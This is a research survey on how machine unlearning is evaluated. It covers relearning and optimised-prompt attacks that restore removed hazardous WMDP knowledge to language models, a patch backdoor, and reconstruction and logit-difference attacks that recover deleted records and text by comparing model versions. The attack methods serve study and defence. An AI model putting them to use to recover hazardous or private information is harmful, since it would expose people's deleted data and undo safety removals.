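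*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a relearning experiment by Łucki and colleagues on WMDP, a benchmark of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because it tests knowledge that ordinary models learned in pretraining.

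The more examples a tester trains an unlearned model on, the harder it is to tell whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it from the examples. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) addresses this by training the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed and checking whether others come back. If the facts are unrelated, like the birthdays of different people, the training cannot teach the missing ones directly.

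### Tests that supply the answer

Questions about different fictitious authors in TOFU are not fully independent. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than the benchmark, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered, presumably because it had learned the question format or patterns that mark the right option. A relearning test that trains on the retain set could produce the same rise in a model that had forgotten the forget set, so the test also needs to be run on a model retrained without that set.

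Prompts can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took an ordinary Llama model that answered 39.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They trained a copy of it on the test answers and used that copy to optimise a string of tokens to place before each question. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 53.8%. That model had never undergone unlearning, so the gain could not have come from recovering unlearned knowledge.

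Feng and colleagues think the string used in the attack may carry the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that answering 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold the answers, but this does not show that it does. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had or pick the right letter. Either way, a rise in accuracy after such an attack does not prove that unlearning failed.

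*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines attacks that use soft tokens, which are input vectors that an attacker can adjust freely and that need not match any word. With ten or fewer soft tokens, the attack could make a model produce random strings of more than 400 characters. Because the attack can extract text that was never in the training data, its success can't distinguish an unlearned model from the original.

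The answer format can also reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. With one optimised string, an unlearned model answered 53.9% of the biology questions correctly when it had to choose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. After further training, models unlearned with NPO also recovered their accuracy on letters but not on the text of the answers. Chatbot operators should probably give more weight to written answers, because those are what users see.

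### Deployed systems

Maini, Lee, Dorna, Cho, Reisizadeh, Gupta and their colleagues all used open models of about one to eight billion parameters, which they had themselves trained on the forget set. None of them tested a commercial product or compared an unlearned model with one pretrained from scratch without the forget set. Their results therefore do not show how closely unlearning in a deployed system would match retraining.

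When tuning the methods, Dorna and colleagues worked in a position similar to an operator's. They gave each method 27 tuning attempts but chose among them without the privacy measures, because they considered it impractical to rely on scores that need a retrained model. They used a retrained model only for the final comparison.

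## Where even a perfect match falls short

An unlearning method meets the formal definition if its models have the same distribution as retrained ones. Even then, the deleted material may appear in the outputs, and someone who kept a copy of the original model may be able to extract more of it than they could before the deletion.

### Removing examples or removing a concept

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a data set of simple shapes. The original model classifies every shape correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still gets the two circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but gets the star wrong, because fewer other stars remain. That is the correct result if the owner only wanted to withdraw three examples, but a failure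 if the owner wanted a model that cannot recognise circles or stars.

Triantafillou and colleagues call the first aim untraining and the second unlearning. For untraining, the target is the usual retrained model, $A(D \setminus S)$. For unlearning, let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that show the unwanted concept or behaviour, of which the forget set $S$ may be only a sample. The target is then

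$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

a model trained without any circles or stars. The two targets are the same if the forget set already contains every relevant example. They differ most when it contains only a few typical ones that the model has hardly memorised, since untraining then changes almost nothing.

The two aims also need different tests. A membership inference attack may find no trace of the two deleted circles in a model that still recognises every circle. That is a good result for untraining but not evidence that the model has lost the concept.

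Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that a retrained model can relearn a behaviour from a few leftover examples. They added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and labelled all of these images as one class, so that the trained network would assign any image with the patch to that class. Retraining without 80% of the altered images did not remove the effect. On CIFAR-10, that leaves about 100 altered images among nearly 50,000.

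One approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining here. It shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, and it removed the patch's effect when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the altered images. This success would have lowered a score based on closeness to a model retrained without that 10%. But the method also reduced test accuracy significantly, and it failed completely when the corruption was labels swapped between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

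### Why the full set may be unknown

When the goal is to remove a concept, the proper reference is a model retrained without any of the relevant examples, but an operator may have no way to list them. A training set collected from the web is too large to check by hand, and people who work with someone else's pretrained model may not have its data. The forget set doesn't show which other examples are relevant either, since a set of two circles and a star could stand for "circles and stars" or for "all shapes".

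Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use Spider-Man as an example. An operator could remove every copyrighted picture of the character that a search finds, but photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes would remain. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also delete a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

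They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they did contain people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. The model can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse, even though in this respect it is already the retrained model that an unlearning method would try to match.

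A language model can also complete a passage word for word after being retrained without it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes removing passages that an earlier model could complete exactly, then pretraining models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. The filter also removed other texts that shared a long enough run of tokens with those passages. The new models still completed some of the passages exactly, either because near-copies had slipped through the filter or because the wording was easy to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with another model, and many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Completing a standard licence is weak evidence that one particular copy influenced the model.

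The full set may not exist for some abilities. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any photograph. They exclude such abilities from their definition.

### Comparing the models from before and after deletion

Retraining can also reveal the deleted data to someone who has both versions of the model. The one-weight model outputs 8 before the deletion and 4 after it. Anyone who knows that it outputs the mean of its data, and that it started with four numbers, can calculate the deleted number: 4 × 8 − 3 × 4 = 20. Neither output is enough alone. The retraining was exact, so a better match would not have prevented this.

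Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extend this to linear regression with many weights. If $w_D$ and $w_R$ are the original and retrained weights and $x$ is the deleted record's list of features, then

$$C(w_D - w_R) = \alpha x.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the training inputs vary, and $\alpha$ is the retrained model's error on the deleted record. An attacker doesn't have $C$ but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. The attacker can also eliminate the unknown $\alpha$, because linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1. If the left-hand side is (6, 10, 2) and the last entry belongs to the constant, dividing by 2 gives (3, 5, 1), so the deleted person's features were 3 and 5.

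This attack needs the model's weights from both before and after the deletion. Bertran and colleagues used them to recover close likenesses of deleted CIFAR-10 images from a simple classifier. A standard membership attack on a single linear model of income data did little better than guessing, so the deletion created most of the risk.

The attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) needs much less access. The attacker can only send inputs to the two models and read the class probabilities, but also has some similar data. The attacker trains substitute models on those data, then retrains them with single records removed. A classifier then learns to recognise how a record's probabilities change when that record is deleted.

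In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained each target model on 5,000 records, then retrained it from scratch without one of them. The table gives the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model and data | Attack on original only | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
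| Logistic regression, Instagram locations | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The first two models leaked almost nothing before the deletion. The digits network leaked very little even afterwards, presumably because losing one digit hardly changed its outputs. But an evaluator can miss a deletion when the original and retrained models barely differ, as *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows using exact retraining.

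One record in 5,000 has more influence than one in several million, so these figures probably overstate the risk for large models. Deleting records in groups also reduces the risk. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten records at once from the logistic regression model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842. Publishing only the predicted class, without probabilities, reduced the attack to near guessing. Differential privacy also worked, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

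### Extracting deleted text

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between two language models to recover the deleted text. They call their retraining "exact unlearning", but it repeats only the fine-tuning stage, as in the language-model benchmarks.

Their attacker knows the start of each deleted passage and has either the weights of both models or the raw token scores saved from each. To guess the next token, the attacker computes

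$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}),$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the token's probabilities under the original and retrained models, and $w$ is above 1 to exaggerate the difference. Suppose a patient's record continues with "asthma". The original model gives "diabetes" 0.4 and "asthma" 0.3, and the retrained model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The original model alone would pick "diabetes". With $w = 2$, the scores are 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4 for "diabetes" and 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9 for "asthma", so the attacker picks the right word. A filter excludes tokens that the original model considers extremely unlikely.

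The table gives the share of deleted passages whose remaining text came out exactly right. The medical records were synthetic.

| Data and model | Retrained only | Original only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

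The last column is best compared with the one before it, because an attacker who has both models could have attacked the original anyway. By that comparison, deletion roughly doubled the leak for Phi-1.5 on the news articles and raised it by about a seventh for Llama 2. But the first column shows that deletion protected very well against anyone who had only the new model. Deletion therefore still seems worthwhile for a model that few people could copy. It is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies users have downloaded.

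Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated text ten times the size of the forget set reduced the leak only slightly. Noise strong enough to stop most of the extra leakage left the model little better on the retain set than before any fine-tuning.

### Risks to people who did not ask for deletion

One person's deletion can expose someone else. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a published median. Suppose five people are aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so the median is 40. The 60-year-old asks for deletion, and the owner correctly recomputes the median of the other four. If the rule is to take the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, the exact age of someone who did not ask for deletion.

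Cohen and colleagues concede that an exact median isn't private to begin with. They therefore construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy, and prove that anyone who controls a small number of the records can reconstruct nearly the whole data set by deleting those records one at a time. The attack works against any method that matches retraining after each deletion. Matching retraining therefore doesn't guarantee privacy for the people whose records remain, although the task is artificial and Cohen and colleagues say that their result is no reason to reject existing algorithms.

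A deletion request can also reveal information about other deleted data. Suppose someone reads a message from Alice, then requests the deletion of her data and the data of whoever the message mentioned. Even if the model is perfectly retrained, an observer who knows this plan and finds that Bob's data is missing can infer that Alice wrote about Bob. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that because requests can depend on earlier data in this way, indistinguishability from retraining is a flawed standard for deletion privacy. The objection is sound when requests depend on earlier data or outputs, but weaker when people make their requests independently.

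### Choosing the reference

A retrained model's output also depends on the training procedure. Suppose an owner retrains the one-weight model on 2, 4 and 6 by starting from 12 and taking three descent steps of size 0.1. The output is 8.1, though with more steps it would approach 4. Compared with 8.1, the original model's output of 8 looks nearly perfect, and the owner could claim that no unlearning was necessary. The forging argument showed that the training procedure has to be fixed, and the same requirement applies to an ordinary evaluation.

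*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends a reference model trained with the same settings as the original. If that takes too much compute, it accepts a substitute as long as researchers say what the substitute approximates. One option is to repeat only the stage that used the forget set, this time without it, but this does not remove anything the model learned about the same facts in pretraining. Another is a checkpoint saved before the forget set was introduced, but that also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. A smaller retrained model avoids both problems, though it may memorise different things from the original.

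Results also depend on the original model that unlearning starts from. Lanyon and colleagues point out that a method with no randomness always returns the same unlearned model from the same original. Many researchers repeat unlearning with different seeds but use only one original model, so their results can look more stable than they are.

Someone also has to decide which retrained models count as acceptable. Suppose three models retrained with different seeds give a deleted answer 40%, 10% and 1% of the time. An unlearned model that gives it 25% of the time passes if any rate in that range is acceptable, but fails if the third model is the reference. The whole range is a reasonable standard for privacy, because none of the three models trained on the answer. An operator who wants to keep the answer from users might accept only the third model, selecting for secrecy among models that all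 meet the definition.

Bogen and colleagues imagine a copyright case in which a developer retrains a model without an artist's work, gets a similar picture anyway and argues that the work wasn't the cause. They reject this argument because copies or derivative works may remain in the data. They also doubt the artist's opposite argument, that a different picture proves the work's influence, because two training runs on identical data can produce quite different pictures. Repeating the training many times would deal with this variation, but not with any copies or derivative works left in the data.

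### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that try to match a model retrained on everything except a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. Bogen and colleagues use "unlearning" broadly but divide it into removal, which concerns the training data, and suppression, which concerns outputs.

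| Aim | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Bogen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match retraining without the listed examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning | Removal |
| Match retraining without every example of a concept | Unlearning | Machine unlearning, if someone can list the examples | Removal, if someone can list the examples |
| Prevent certain outputs | Outside both definitions | Suppression, refusal or editing | Suppression |

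The disagreement in the first row is about words. Two of the groups give the same task opposite names, and no experiment could show which name is right. Yoon and colleagues follow the older usage, while Triantafillou and colleagues draw a neat parallel with training and learning. Yoon and colleagues would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, if each qualifier came with a definite reference model. That seems the most practical solution, because a reader who knows which data the reference model leaves out can interpret the results under either vocabulary.

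Other differences are about aims. All three groups accept that a retrained model may reproduce deleted content if the remaining data support it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a correctly unlearned model should then reproduce it too. That is compatible with Bogen and colleagues' conclusion that removal can't be relied on to keep a model's outputs from infringing copyright or violating privacy.

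A perfect match can also remove something useful. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If a retrained model lacks that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it to match. Blocking the copied solutions while keeping the skill may be a good product decision, but it doesn't remove the data's influence.

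In another example, Cho and colleagues asked image generators trained without any Van Gogh pictures for images in his style. These models consistently produced a different style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods scored 98% and 100% on a standard test, which only checks that a classifier no longer labels the images as Van Gogh's. But their images looked nothing like the retrained models'. This is a failure if the aim is to match retraining, but an artist's estate that wants the imitations to stop would probably be satisfied, if the old style did not return under other prompts.

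One factual question is whether a method can remove a whole concept when it has only some of the examples. Triantafillou and colleagues treat this as an open research problem, while Bogen and colleagues doubt there is a suitable way to turn such open-ended aims into an algorithm. Goel and colleagues' results partly support each side, since the same method succeeded on the white patch and failed on the swapped labels. The answer may depend on how uniform the concept is. Every image with the patch contains the same few pixels, but no such feature marks everything related to Spider-Man, and people would disagree about what counts as related.

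Bogen and colleagues say it is also unsettled how the European right to erasure applies to trained models. Blocking outputs might be enough if the right is mainly about what other people can see, but would not be if it covers the influence of personal data on the weights. They point to a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.
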